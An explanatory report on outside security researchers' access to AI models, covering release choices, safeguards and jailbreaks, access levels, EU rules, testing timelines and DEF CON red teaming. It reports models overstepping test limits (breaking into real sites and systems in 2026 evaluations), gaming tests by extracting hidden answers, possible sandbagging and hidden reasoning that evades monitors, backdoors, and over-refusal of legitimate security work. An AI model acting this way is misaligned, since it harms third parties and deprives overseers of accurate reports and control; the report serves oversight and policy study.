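# Outside security researchers' access to AI models, and how it informs the trade-off between misuse and usefulness

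## The release decision and what outside researchers can tell a developer

Before a company releases an AI model, it has to decide who may use it and under what restrictions. A wide release brings in people who will do useful work with the model along with some who will try to cause harm with it, and on the day of the decision the company is largely guessing at the size of both effects. Outside researchers can replace part of that guess with measurements. The term covers anyone who tests a model without working for its developer, whether the developer invited them, hired them or has never heard of them: specialist testing firms, government institutes, university groups, hobbyists, and the crowds at the public red-teaming events of the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023 and 2024. (Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or cause harm, with its owner's consent.)

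### Models, weights and safeguards

The models are large neural networks, whose rules are learned in training rather than written by hand. They consist of layers of simple connected units that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that drew on more than 100 experts, explains that training adjusts the strength of the connections when the model makes mistakes. These strengths are called weights, and once training ends they can be stored as a file of numbers. Producing that file for a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying it costs almost nothing, and anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model.

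Most people use a model through the developer's service, either in a chat application or through an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send requests to the model. Every request passes through machines the developer controls, so the developer can log or block it, close the account that sent it, or change the model for everyone overnight. Someone who has a copy of the weights can run the model on their own hardware, so sensitive data stays with them, and can adapt it to a minority language or a medical office. They can also retrain it to remove any restrictions it came with, and no one else sees their requests.

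Those restrictions are called safeguards, a term that covers everything that limits harmful use. Some are part of the model's weights, because the developer trains the model to refuse certain requests. Others run outside the model, such as the classifiers that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes as separate AI systems that detect potential misuse and prevent the main model from responding. Developers can also check accounts and monitor use, which helps against someone who spreads a harmful project over many requests that look harmless.

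All of these safeguards can be bypassed to some degree. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards should block, and a universal jailbreak works across a whole class of harmful tasks. Bengio and colleagues cite one crowd-sourced collection of more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models, and they judged in early 2026 that attack success rates were falling but still relatively high. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks, so it aims to make the remaining ones take enough time and resources that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. Outsiders' findings can change a release. Poireault reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026) that Claude Fable 5 returned to the market in July 2026 with a new classifier, after a reported jailbreak had prompted US export controls.

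Safeguards can also be too strict. A classifier produces a false positive when it blocks a harmless request, and a model over-refuses when it turns down legitimate requests because they resemble harmful ones. This resemblance is why tightening a safeguard usually results in fewer jailbreaks but more false positives.

### Why the same request can serve attack and defence

Suppose someone asks a model to search a web server's code for mistakes that would let a stranger read private files. If the model finds one, the person could use it to write a patch or to write a program that attacks every server that has not yet installed the patch. Knowledge or work that can serve both purposes is called dual use, and a defender and an attacker can ask for it in exactly the same words.

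The overlap also shows up in measurements. Bengio and colleagues report that in the final round of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, one AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted in real software, along with others that nobody had planted. The contest was about defence, but an attacker running the same system would find the same share of vulnerabilities.

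Attackers and defenders may not gain equally. A hospital or a power company needs assurance that an AI tool is reliable before using it on its systems, and Bengio and colleagues point out that standard methods for giving that assurance don't exist yet, while attackers can do without them. But defenders can often search their own code openly and fix what they find before anyone else looks. Which side gains more depends partly on who gets the model first.

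OpenAI concluded in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that the risk of a cyber capability depends on the user as well as the model. If the wording of a request doesn't show whether the person asking is a defender or an attacker, their identity and record might. Developers therefore need options between releasing a capability to everyone and withholding it from everyone.

### The range of release choices

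*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. These levels mostly reflect how much of the system people can access. For misuse, it helps to divide the range slightly differently, by who has access and how much the safeguards block.

| Choice | Who can use the model | What the developer can still change later | Example |
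|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | The developer's staff and any testers it invites | Everything | Google's Flamingo |
| Vetted users only | People and organisations whose identity and purpose the developer has checked | Safeguards, accounts, the model itself | Claude Mythos 5.2 |
| General release with safeguards | Any customer, with blocks on dangerous topics | The same | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| General release with few safeguards | Any customer, with little blocking beyond trained refusals | The same; the developer can add blocks | Claude Opus 4.6, as regards cyberattacks |
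| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the file | Future versions only | DeepSeek R1 |

Two rows of the table can describe the same model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations in security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. So a developer can make a separate decision for each group of users.

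A developer can also change its release decision as it learns more. In April 2026 Anthropic gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected partners and said it had no plans to make the model generally available, because it wanted better safeguards first. The software developer Simon Willison, who was not among the partners, quoted the announcement on his blog and called the extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off". Less than three months later a public version of a model in the same class was on sale, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Staged release means widening access step by step and watching for trouble at each step. If nobody looks hard during a stage, or nobody can report what they see, the stage only delays the release.

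Open weights are an exception because their release can't be reversed. Hosting sites can delete a model, which will stop many casual users, but copies already on private machines remain, and the developer can't force a fix on them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) singles out the choice of release channel for this reason. Researchers are looking for options between open and closed release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) discusses splitting a model between the user's device and the developer's server, and releasing an encrypted model that accepts only inputs the developer has encrypted, but it presents such schemes as topics for research, with open questions about theft.

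A developer needs more evidence before releasing an open-weight model than before releasing a hosted one. If it underestimates the danger of a hosted model, it can add a classifier after release, but it can't reverse the same mistake with an open-weight model.

### Added harm, added benefit and the view from inside

Any of these choices turns on two quantities: the harm the release adds and the benefit it adds. The word "adds" is important. People can already do a good deal with search engines, existing security tools and older models, so the relevant figure is the marginal risk, meaning the risk a release contributes beyond what those already allow. For a single person and a single harmful task, the corresponding measure is uplift:

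$$\text{uplift} = P(\text{success with the model}) - P(\text{success without it})$$

In an invented example, if 10 in 100 novices could complete a task with the internet alone and 15 in 100 could do it with both the internet and the model, the uplift is five percentage points. Estimating the added harm also requires knowing how many people would try and how much damage a success would do, and a model may increase both. Benefits are also measured against what would have happened without the model. A flaw that a security team fixes with the model's help counts in full only if the team would otherwise have missed it or fixed it too late.

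Safeguards reduce both misuse and usefulness, because they stop some attackers and some defenders. A release's marginal risk is the risk it adds beyond that of models already available, so once a capable model is freely downloadable, releasing another of similar ability adds little and looks safe. Bengio and colleagues warn that a run of such releases, each with an acceptable marginal risk, can still add up to a large increase in total risk.

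A developer is badly placed to estimate either quantity alone, most obviously because it has a financial stake in the answer. A company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival, while much of the harm from misuse falls on people who are not its customers. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, say that third parties are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework". This scepticism is reasonable even if nobody lies, because public documents rarely give the exact conditions of a test, so a reader can't tell whether the result would hold elsewhere or whether the company softened an unwelcome finding.

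Even a company with no commercial interest would lack some of the expertise needed to assess its models. It would need people who know power grids to judge what a model adds to an attack on one, and virologists to judge what it adds in a virology laboratory. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, add that internal teams can overlook flaws because they know the system's design and share its assumptions. OpenAI largely agrees in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), and gives protection against blind spots and self-confirmation as reasons for inviting outsiders. There is some evidence of this problem in reports, noted by Bengio and colleagues, that third parties built extra software around certain models and got stronger hacking performance than the tests before release had shown. When a test doesn't show an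 ability, the developer can't tell from that result alone whether the model lacks the ability or the test failed to draw it out.

A developer that runs its own service can see requests, but not whether someone who asked about a flaw went on to patch it or break in. OpenAI acknowledges that it may have less direct visibility into who its customers are and what they are doing when they reach its models through another company's platform. With open weights, the developer sees neither the requests nor what follows. Before release, there is no ordinary use to observe, only trials by staff and invited users.

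Outside researchers usually don't know what data the developer trained on or how the model did in internal tests, and most can't see how the public uses it. Harrington and Vermeulen examined six developers in 2024 and found that none shared information on usage trends. Outside measurements therefore work best when added to what the developer knows.

### Access to test and access to use

News reports and company announcements often describe giving "researchers" early or special access to a model, which can mean two different things. Some researchers get access to test the model for dangers, while others get it to use the model for security work. The two arrangements are easy to confuse because both groups may include the same kinds of experts, may have to prove who they are, and may get a version with fewer safeguards than the public one.

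When researchers have access to test a model, the model is the object of study. If they work for a separate organisation, this is called a third-party evaluation. Testers want to know the worst the model can do and whether its safeguards hold. To find the worst it can do, they often need a helpful-only model, a version without trained refusals, because a refusal hides whether the model could have done the task. OpenAI says that organisations testing for cyber and biological dangers tried its models both with and without safeguards. It also had biology experts try their own scenarios on a helpful-only model and score how much it would help a novice and how much it would help an expert like themselves. OpenAI used the scores in its assessments for releasing ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Such expert judgements of uplift are weaker evidence than watching novices attempt the task, but the company's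 own engineers could hardly have supplied them.

How much outside tests reveal about a model depends on the access, technical information and time the evaluators have. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) says all three are typically limited, and argues that with better access, fewer dangers would go unnoticed.

In access to use, people use the model as a tool to find and fix flaws in software. They might be a bank's security team or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program. OpenAI announced in April 2026 that it was expanding its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. Those in the highest tiers could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant trained to refuse less security work. This is vetted access, in which the developer applies fewer safeguards to people whose identity and purpose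 it has checked.

Participants in such a programme don't have to report on the model's dangers, but their work still produces evidence. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), some of OpenAI's security partners had complained that earlier models sometimes refused dual-use questions, and the company designed the new variant, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to reduce that friction. Such complaints establish that safeguards can hinder legitimate work. To judge the size of the problem, a developer would also need to know how many legitimate requests the models refused and how much the refusals disrupted users' work.

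Access to test a model mostly yields evidence about added harm, and access to use it mostly yields evidence about added benefit, but each can yield some evidence about the other. Testers who send a model harmless requests can count false positives. OpenAI reports that its Codex Security tool, which scans code and proposes fixes, has contributed to fixing more than 3,000 vulnerabilities of critical or high severity. That count appears to measure benefit, but it doesn't show how many of those flaws the owners would have found anyway. It also gives some idea of what an attacker could find with a similar tool if they got to the same code first.

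In both arrangements the developer normally chooses who takes part. Harrington and Vermeulen found that this lets companies favour research that matches their own priorities or threatens them less commercially, and a list of approved security partners could be biased in the same way. Large firms with a contact at the developer can report when a safeguard gets in their way, but a lone maintainer who never applied or was turned down usually can't.

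## Levels of access, and the arguments for and against granting them

A developer that invites outside testers has to decide what to give them and for how long. Some testers get a few days and can only send the model requests, while others get weeks, a version without trained refusals, and the developer's own test results. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, by Jacob Charnock and colleagues, combines the three limits on an outside test (access to the model, information about it, and time) into levels called AL1, AL2 and AL3.

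### What a developer can grant

Knowing roughly how a language model produces text makes the terms for model access easier to understand. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A request passes through the model's layers, and each layer produces intermediate numbers called activations. The last layer gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Software turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token.

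With black-box access, a tester sends requests and reads the answers. With grey-box access, the tester also sees some of the numbers behind an answer, such as the probability of each token, and can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples the tester chooses. White-box access adds all the activations, which the tester can alter while the model runs, and the gradients, which measure how much the output would shift if a number inside the model changed. The developer can grant all of this without handing over the weights, because the tester's software can send instructions to the developer's machines and get the measurements back.

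Information covers what the developer trained the model on, how it has set the model up for users, how its own tests went and what safeguards it uses. The developer can share any of these in outline or in full. The least it can offer about its own tests is a yes-or-no assurance. Charnock and colleagues give the example of OpenAI confirming to METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do unaided, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. At most, a developer could share complete reports and transcripts, which would let a tester judge how hard the model had been pushed.

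What testers can do with their access depends on how much time they have. In one to three weeks, they mostly run existing tests. Designing a new test, debugging it and repeating it takes longer. A detailed account of the training data is also of little use if they don't have time to read it.

### Helpful-only versions and written reasoning

Even with black-box access, a tester can learn a lot from the right version of the model. On the public version, the chance of getting a harmful result is a product of two things:

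$$P(\text{harmful success}) = P(\text{safeguards let the request through}) \times P(\text{model succeeds once it is through})$$

Suppose a tester attempts a dangerous task 100 times on the public version and succeeds twice. That result could come from a very capable model whose safeguards stop 98% of attempts, or from a model that can barely do the task and whose safeguards stop nothing. A new jailbreak would suddenly make the first model dangerous but would hardly change the second. A helpful-only version, with the classifiers also switched off, lets the tester measure the model's capability separately from its safeguards. Running the same task on both versions shows how much the developer is relying on those safeguards.

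Seeing a model's written reasoning helps testers work out why it gave a wrong answer. The model may have lacked the knowledge, or it may have done badly on purpose because it recognised a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, but developers may hide it from users or show only a summary. OpenAI gave several testing organisations direct access to the chain of thought, and says that some sandbagging or scheming might be visible only there.

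METR (2026) had this access when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, along with a "railfree" version of the model and information about incidents inside the company. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task (in hours of human work) at which a model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, for instance by extracting hidden answers. Its time horizon is about 11 hours if METR counts the cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counts the cheating as success. METR considers neither number robust, but a tester who could see only which tasks the model had passed would have had only the larger one.

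A model's written reasoning is good evidence only if the model hasn't learned to disguise it. METR was reassured that OpenAI doesn't train against the chain of thought, because a model penalised for what it writes there can learn to write something else. METR would be more worried by a later model with far fewer visible faults, because that model might have learned to evade detection. METR says ruling this out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which tests before release don't normally include. MindStudio, a software vendor, describes OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra as harder to monitor and suspects that it does more of its reasoning in a form people can't read. If so, access to the chain of thought will be less useful than it was.

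### What each level adds

AL1 combines black-box access with a modest amount of information. The tester gets the helpful-only version, the chain of thought and earlier snapshots of the model from training, and can turn the classifiers on or off. The developer also discloses the standing instructions it gives the model (the system prompt), which dangerous topics the training data included or left out, and how well its filters perform. Unlike someone who tests the public version after release, an AL1 tester can tell whether the model lacks an ability or is blocked from using it, and can report a danger while the developer is still free to act on it. AL1 mainly exposes the helpful-only version and the model's answers, which a rival could collect in bulk to train an imitation.

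Charnock and colleagues are not quite consistent about how much time AL1 testers get. Their table gives these testers at least 20 business days, which they say is enough to repeat tests and design new ones, but elsewhere in the text they say AL1 testers lack the time for either. The table is probably the better guide, since it matches the European rules they are interpreting.

AL2 adds token probabilities, control over how the software picks tokens, the responses of the classifiers, and fine-tuning without a filter on the examples. The probabilities help with rare answers. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance that $n$ attempts all miss it is $(1-p)^n$. For an answer that comes up once in 1,000 attempts, a tester who tries 1,000 times has a 37% chance of never seeing it, and needs about 3,000 attempts to bring that below 5%. With token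 probabilities there is no need to wait for the answer to turn up:

$$\log P(\text{answer}) = \sum_i \log P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{request and earlier tokens})$$

The method takes a single pass through the model, but it works only for an answer the tester has already written down. A model can phrase the same dangerous content in many other ways, so testers still need to sample its answers.

Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training has hidden. Letting testers fine-tune a model matters most when users can do so too, as with open weights or a service that lets customers train their own version, because the tests then measure abilities an attacker could really have. Access to the classifiers' responses shows a tester how each filter classified a request, while an ordinary user sees only that something blocked it. However, granting access reveals clues to the model's size and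 internal design, which researchers have worked out from token probabilities before. It also reveals what gets past the developer's filters, and a record of this would help attackers if it leaked.

AL3 adds the full activations and gradients, training towards any objective the tester specifies, direct access to the classifiers, complete internal reports, the thresholds at which filters act, and more than 20 business days. It can uncover dangers that requests may never trigger. A backdoor, for example, is a behaviour planted in a model that appears only after a particular signal, so a tester who doesn't know the signal could send requests for months without seeing the behaviour. Sandbagging can be similarly hard to detect. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, raised the problem when Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a low rate of deception, which could have meant that the model was honest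 or that it had recognised the tests. A tester with white-box access could look for the pattern of activations associated with recognising a test, try to weaken it, and run the test again.

The evidence for AL3 comes from open-weight models, where researchers with internal access have found harmful behaviour that they missed when testing only with requests and answers. According to Charnock and colleagues, as of January 2026 no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model. The techniques should carry over, since closed models are also neural networks, but nobody had shown how much outsiders would find with them beyond what a developer's own staff can find with the same access. AL3 also exposes the most information about a model. Testers with gradients and activations have a better chance of reverse-engineering it, and an attacker could use a leaked list of filter thresholds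 to work out how far a request can go without triggering the filters.

The three things a developer can grant don't substitute for one another very well, but information can sometimes replace model access. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI fine-tuned them to make them as dangerous as it could. Few outside groups have the computing power to repeat that, so OpenAI showed outside groups its methods and results instead. It changed the final procedure in response to their criticisms.

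Claims that a tester had "AL2 access" need some care, because sources define the levels differently. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, uses the same three levels but puts the raw chain of thought at AL2 instead of AL1. It also includes access to the weights in AL3.

### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

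Charnock and colleagues designed the levels partly to clarify vague wording in European rules. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way of meeting them. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code, a company must have independent outside evaluators test a model for systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. This is not required if the model is no riskier than one the company has already assessed, or if the company searches early and finds no qualified evaluators.

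The Code requires that the evaluators get "adequate access", including, "as appropriate", access to activations, gradients, logits, chains of thought and the model version with the fewest safeguards. They must also get relevant information, computing power and engineering support. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. After release, companies must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought and a version with minimal safeguards. Companies must not retaliate against those who test in good faith.

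The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether by best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these three standards to AL1, AL2 and AL3. They treat AL1 as the minimum, arguing that the Code already requires a helpful-only version and the chain of thought after release, and that supplying them earlier should cost about as much. They call AL2 the state of the art because companies have granted various parts of it at different times. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, gave the British and American government institutes details of their safeguards, including classifier scores.

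This mapping is one interpretation, and the paper acknowledges that the Code leaves room for others. Parts of the Code suggest that AL1 will often be insufficient. According to its first recital, companies will often have to adopt at least the state of the art unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk, and it is hard to see how black-box tests could conclusively rule out a hidden ability. But the phrase "as appropriate" lets a company argue that a given test doesn't need gradients, and the Code tells companies to take account of the security risks of deeper access. Compliance with the 20-business-day provision is easier to check than whether a company gave deep enough access.

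### How long testers have had

Most of the known testing periods are well short of 20 business days. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected the periods that companies and testers had made public up to April 2026. The blogger did the research with an AI model and spot-checked the results, but quotes the original documents. MindStudio reports that Apollo had roughly three days with a later model, GPT-6 Astra. In *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Ticong (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to let the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

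| Model | Release | Tester | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days by OpenAI's account, three weeks by METR's |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work; access began four weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | Less than a week |
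| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, which tests for biological dangers | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | Apollo Research | About 3 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 2026 | UK AISI | None |

GPT-5 is the only model here that could have met the Code's figure. METR got access on 10 July 2025 and OpenAI released the model on 7 August, which is exactly 20 working days if access lasted until release. Public documents don't show whether it did. The table doesn't suggest that testing periods are getting longer as models become more capable, and the newest entries are among the shortest. But it includes only the periods somebody chose to publish, and a model may have had other testers. For instance, METR tested Anthropic's Claude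 Fable 5.1, which Anthropic assessed together with Mythos 5.1.

Some companies reported longer periods of access in a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. Google DeepMind said its longest period for Gemini 2.5 Pro was three to five weeks, with safety filters off, and xAI said outsiders had a helpful-only version of Grok 4 for more than five weeks. Neither company named its testers, so nobody can ask them what they did with the time. The institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud.

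Claude Opus 4.6 is the clearest example of the effect of a short testing period. Apollo received a first snapshot of the model on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo concluded that the experiments it needed would take significant time to develop and declined to give a formal assessment, so Anthropic made its release decision without one. A short test can also do harm if readers take "found nothing in three days" to mean that there was nothing to find.

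One way around the problem is to stop tying tests to launches. According to OpenAI, UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and has continued across products. Ongoing testing suits safeguards, which carry over between models, better than it suits a new model's abilities, which nobody can measure until the model exists.

### What more access can correct

Developers that grant little access will miss most dangers. A black-box tester can try only a tiny share of possible requests, and their habits and ideas determine which ones. Hurel and colleagues cite an argument by Stephen Casper and others that a black-box tester who knows nothing about a model's design may also attribute a behaviour to the wrong feature of the request. If the developer's fix then targets that feature, the behaviour will come back when the request is worded differently.

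Better access can also show that a danger is smaller than it looked. A tester with more time can repeat a surprising result, and one who can inspect what the model did can throw out successes caused by a fault in the test. METR's scrutiny kept 270 hours from standing as the result for GPT-5.6 Sol. This argument gets less attention than the one about missed dangers, but a developer that overestimates a danger will block more legitimate work than it needs to, or hold back a model that it could have released.

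The remaining argument for access is that it lets outsiders check what a company claims about itself, but deeper access can also weaken this check. OpenAI's standard terms, which it has published in part, treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential and require its written approval before a tester publishes. The more a finding depends on such material, the more easily the company could suppress it. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR says it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential details, and that METR changed no conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Access therefore improves a test but doesn't make it independent, which depends on the terms of publication and on who chooses and pays the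 tester.

### The security objections

Companies have reasons to hold back other than embarrassment. A tester's access could let someone steal the model, leak what the tester learned about its safeguards, or let a dishonest tester misuse it, and all of it takes up staff time. Hurel and colleagues looked at the security risks in three workshops and further interviews with 39 experts, some of them from AI companies, in a project that Google supported. Their Access–Risk Matrix sets out what each kind of access could contribute to each kind of harm. A high rating means that the access is a primary route to the harm, which would be much harder without it. Medium means it helps materially, and low that it helps only indirectly. These are some of the ratings:

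| What the tester gets | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests and answers | Medium | – | High | Low |
| Reading the model's internals | High | – | Medium | High |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | Medium | Low | High |
| Test data and results | – | Low | Medium | High |

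The ratings are the experts' judgements, and the authors call them indicative. They describe what access makes possible but don't estimate how often it happens, and the authors say some of the threats are hypothetical. The matrix is most useful for distinguishing risks that companies tend to group together under "security".

Theft is the gravest of these risks, because no one can take back a stolen model. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers copies of its LLaMA model, weights included, and someone put the full model on a public file-sharing network. Testers don't always need their own copy, though. A tester who wants to know whether a model recognises tests, as Apollo did, needs to see activations, but the developer can compute those on its own machines and send back only the results. Charnock and colleagues suggest this arrangement or, for the most sensitive work, tests on the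 developer's premises. Some risk remains, since researchers have recovered part of a commercial model using only its public interface. The company already accepts that risk with every customer, although customers don't normally see activations or gradients.

The same comparison helps with leaked knowledge of safeguards. The matrix gives ordinary requests and answers a high rating for bypassing safeguards, but anyone with an account can send requests, so refusing them to a tester would protect very little. Leaked test results or details of how filters work, however, would save attackers the effort of finding the weaknesses themselves. The precautions usually proposed are to share only what a given test needs, leave out details that don't affect the result, and have accounts expire automatically. Auditors in other industries accept such measures, but the measures depend on the tester's own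 security being good. Hurel and colleagues would have developers assess that security before granting access.

A dishonest tester could use a helpful-only model to plan a real attack. Developers can vet testers, much as they check identities in programmes for security professionals, and Hurel and colleagues also recommend that developers log sessions and review patterns of requests. Neither they nor Charnock and colleagues resolve the conflict between logging and the European Commission's code, which bars companies from storing or analysing what evaluators send and receive unless the evaluators expressly permit it. The rule exists because a company that can read the tests can prepare its next model for them, but a developer that keeps no records can't detect misuse. Evaluators could agree to limited logging, or a third party could hold the logs and open them only when there is cause for suspicion,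 though either option would sacrifice some confidentiality or some oversight.

The demands on staff time are a less dramatic objection, but they probably explain more of the short testing periods. Someone has to set up the access, answer questions and monitor its use, often in the weeks before a launch when the same people are busiest. A long test may also delay the release, or the developer may keep changing the model, so that the results apply to a version nobody will use. Charnock and colleagues propose shared standards, so that each arrangement doesn't start from scratch, and one staff member to coordinate. Companies often pay for outside assessments the law doesn't require, and the paper argues from this that the benefits of wider access might outweigh the burden. But these payments show only that companies find some access worth having, and they may still find more of it too burdensome.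 The better argument for AL2 is that companies have already provided most of its parts separately without any reported disaster.

### The test incidents of summer 2026

Outside tests caused security incidents in July 2026 of a kind that these objections mostly overlook. On 4 August, OpenAI described two of them in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026).

The first happened at UK AISI, which was having AI agents (models that use software tools and act on their own) try to break into a simulated computer network. To see what the models could do, AISI had turned off the classifiers against cyberattacks. It had left internet access on so that they could fetch tools as a human attacker would. The instructions named the networks the agents were allowed to attack but didn't explain how they could use the internet. AISI later identified 19 events in which models went beyond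 the limits of the exercise. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another company's models. GPT-5.6 Sol used real accounts and services unrelated to the exercise, and at one point made a server holding attack code reachable from the public internet. The set-up didn't work, and there is no evidence that any outside system used it. AISI's monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the evaluation began, and AISI contained the activity within about an hour.

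The second involved Irregular, a company that tests models for cyber dangers. Irregular told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. The fictional target of one exercise happened to share its name with a real website. A model broke into the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise, and used credentials it found. Irregular paused the evaluations. Its investigation was still under way but had found no effects beyond the site's data.

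The two tests were dangerous because they combined a capable model, few restrictions and a route to the internet. Neither involved stolen weights, leaked safeguards, a dishonest tester or deep access. Both groups were using models with reduced safeguards, which Charnock and colleagues place at AL1, and access to gradients or activations would have made no difference. The matrix has no column for this kind of danger, because Hurel and colleagues deliberately concentrated on hostile people and human error and mostly set aside a model's own misbehaviour. A developer that relied on the matrix to judge these two tests would have rated the access as fairly safe.

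Keeping outsiders away wouldn't have solved the problem, since developers have to run the same tests themselves. The most serious incident of that summer happened in an internal OpenAI evaluation, again with the usual classifiers off. OpenAI says that models looking for the test's solutions got out of a research environment it had considered highly isolated and into the live systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then checked its own records. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic with a model* reports that Anthropic found three incidents in 141,006 cybersecurity runs, or about one in 47,000, in which Claude models reached the systems of real organisations. Anthropic blamed a wrongly configured environment and a misunderstanding with Irregular. Any single run is unlikely to cause such an incident, but developers now make so many runs that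 they should expect some.

Outside testing adds somewhat to this risk. Each additional tester brings another environment that someone has to configure correctly, and Irregular's served several developers, so one mistake there affected more than one company's models. News also travels more slowly between organisations than within one. AISI detected the activity on 28 July and told OpenAI on 3 August. In response, OpenAI announced a review of how it approves internet access and reduced safeguards for testers, what isolation and monitoring it expects of them, when they must stop a test, and how quickly they must report trouble. It did not announce any cut in the access testers receive, which seems right because the faults lay in how the testers ran the models.

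Developers also learned about their models from the incidents. When Anthropic assessed Claude Fable 5.1, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

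## The DEF CON public red-teaming events of 2023 and 2024

Developers have also used public red teaming, in which a large and varied group of volunteers tests their models. In August 2023, eight companies let more than 2,000 people at the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas try to make their chatbots fail. At a second event a year later, the organizers focused on one model and asked participants for stronger evidence. The models are long out of date, but the published results of both events include enough numbers to work out what a developer can learn from a crowd's success rate.

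### How the 2023 event came about

Sven Cattell, Austin Carson and Rumman Chowdhury organised the Generative Red Team Challenge. Cattell founded AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists with its own programme at DEF CON. Carson runs SeedAI, a non-profit that promotes wider access to AI, and Chowdhury leads Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that assesses AI systems.

In AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, Cattell recalls that a few developers were interested until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. People then began publicising its failures, and the companies' lawyers and press officers saw a hacker event as more bad publicity. The organisers gave up in January 2023. Carson revived the plan with a trial at the South by Southwest festival in March, where community college students tested an open-source model. Fortune's *White House is working with hackers to jailbreak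 ChatGPT's safeguards* (2023) reports that the idea caught the attention of US officials there. It fit the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which sets out principles on matters such as privacy and discrimination.

The White House announced the event in May, and its science office helped design the challenges. According to CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*, the companies agreed to take part only after the White House became involved. The eight that supplied models were Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. Microsoft also took part, and Scale AI built the testing platform.

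Under the negotiated terms, participants also wouldn't know which company's model they were using, and the organisers would wait six months before disclosing what people found. Cattell told CyberScoop that the agreements were "more constraining than I'd like".

### Fifty minutes at a laptop

Each participant had 50 minutes at one of 156 laptops to complete as many of the 21 challenges as they could. In one challenge, the model held a credit card number it was supposed to keep secret. In another, it played the administrator of a fictional company's network, and the participant had to talk it into granting them control. In others, participants tried to get the model to produce a wrong sum, a non-existent law, a false claim about a politician, a demeaning statement about a group of people, or instructions for spying on someone. None of the 21 was specifically about biological weapons or attacks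 on real computer systems, the dangers that now matter most in release decisions.

Participants who thought they had met a challenge submitted the conversation for grading. Judges accepted or rejected it and awarded points according to the challenge. The three highest scorers each won a graphics processor worth about $4,500.

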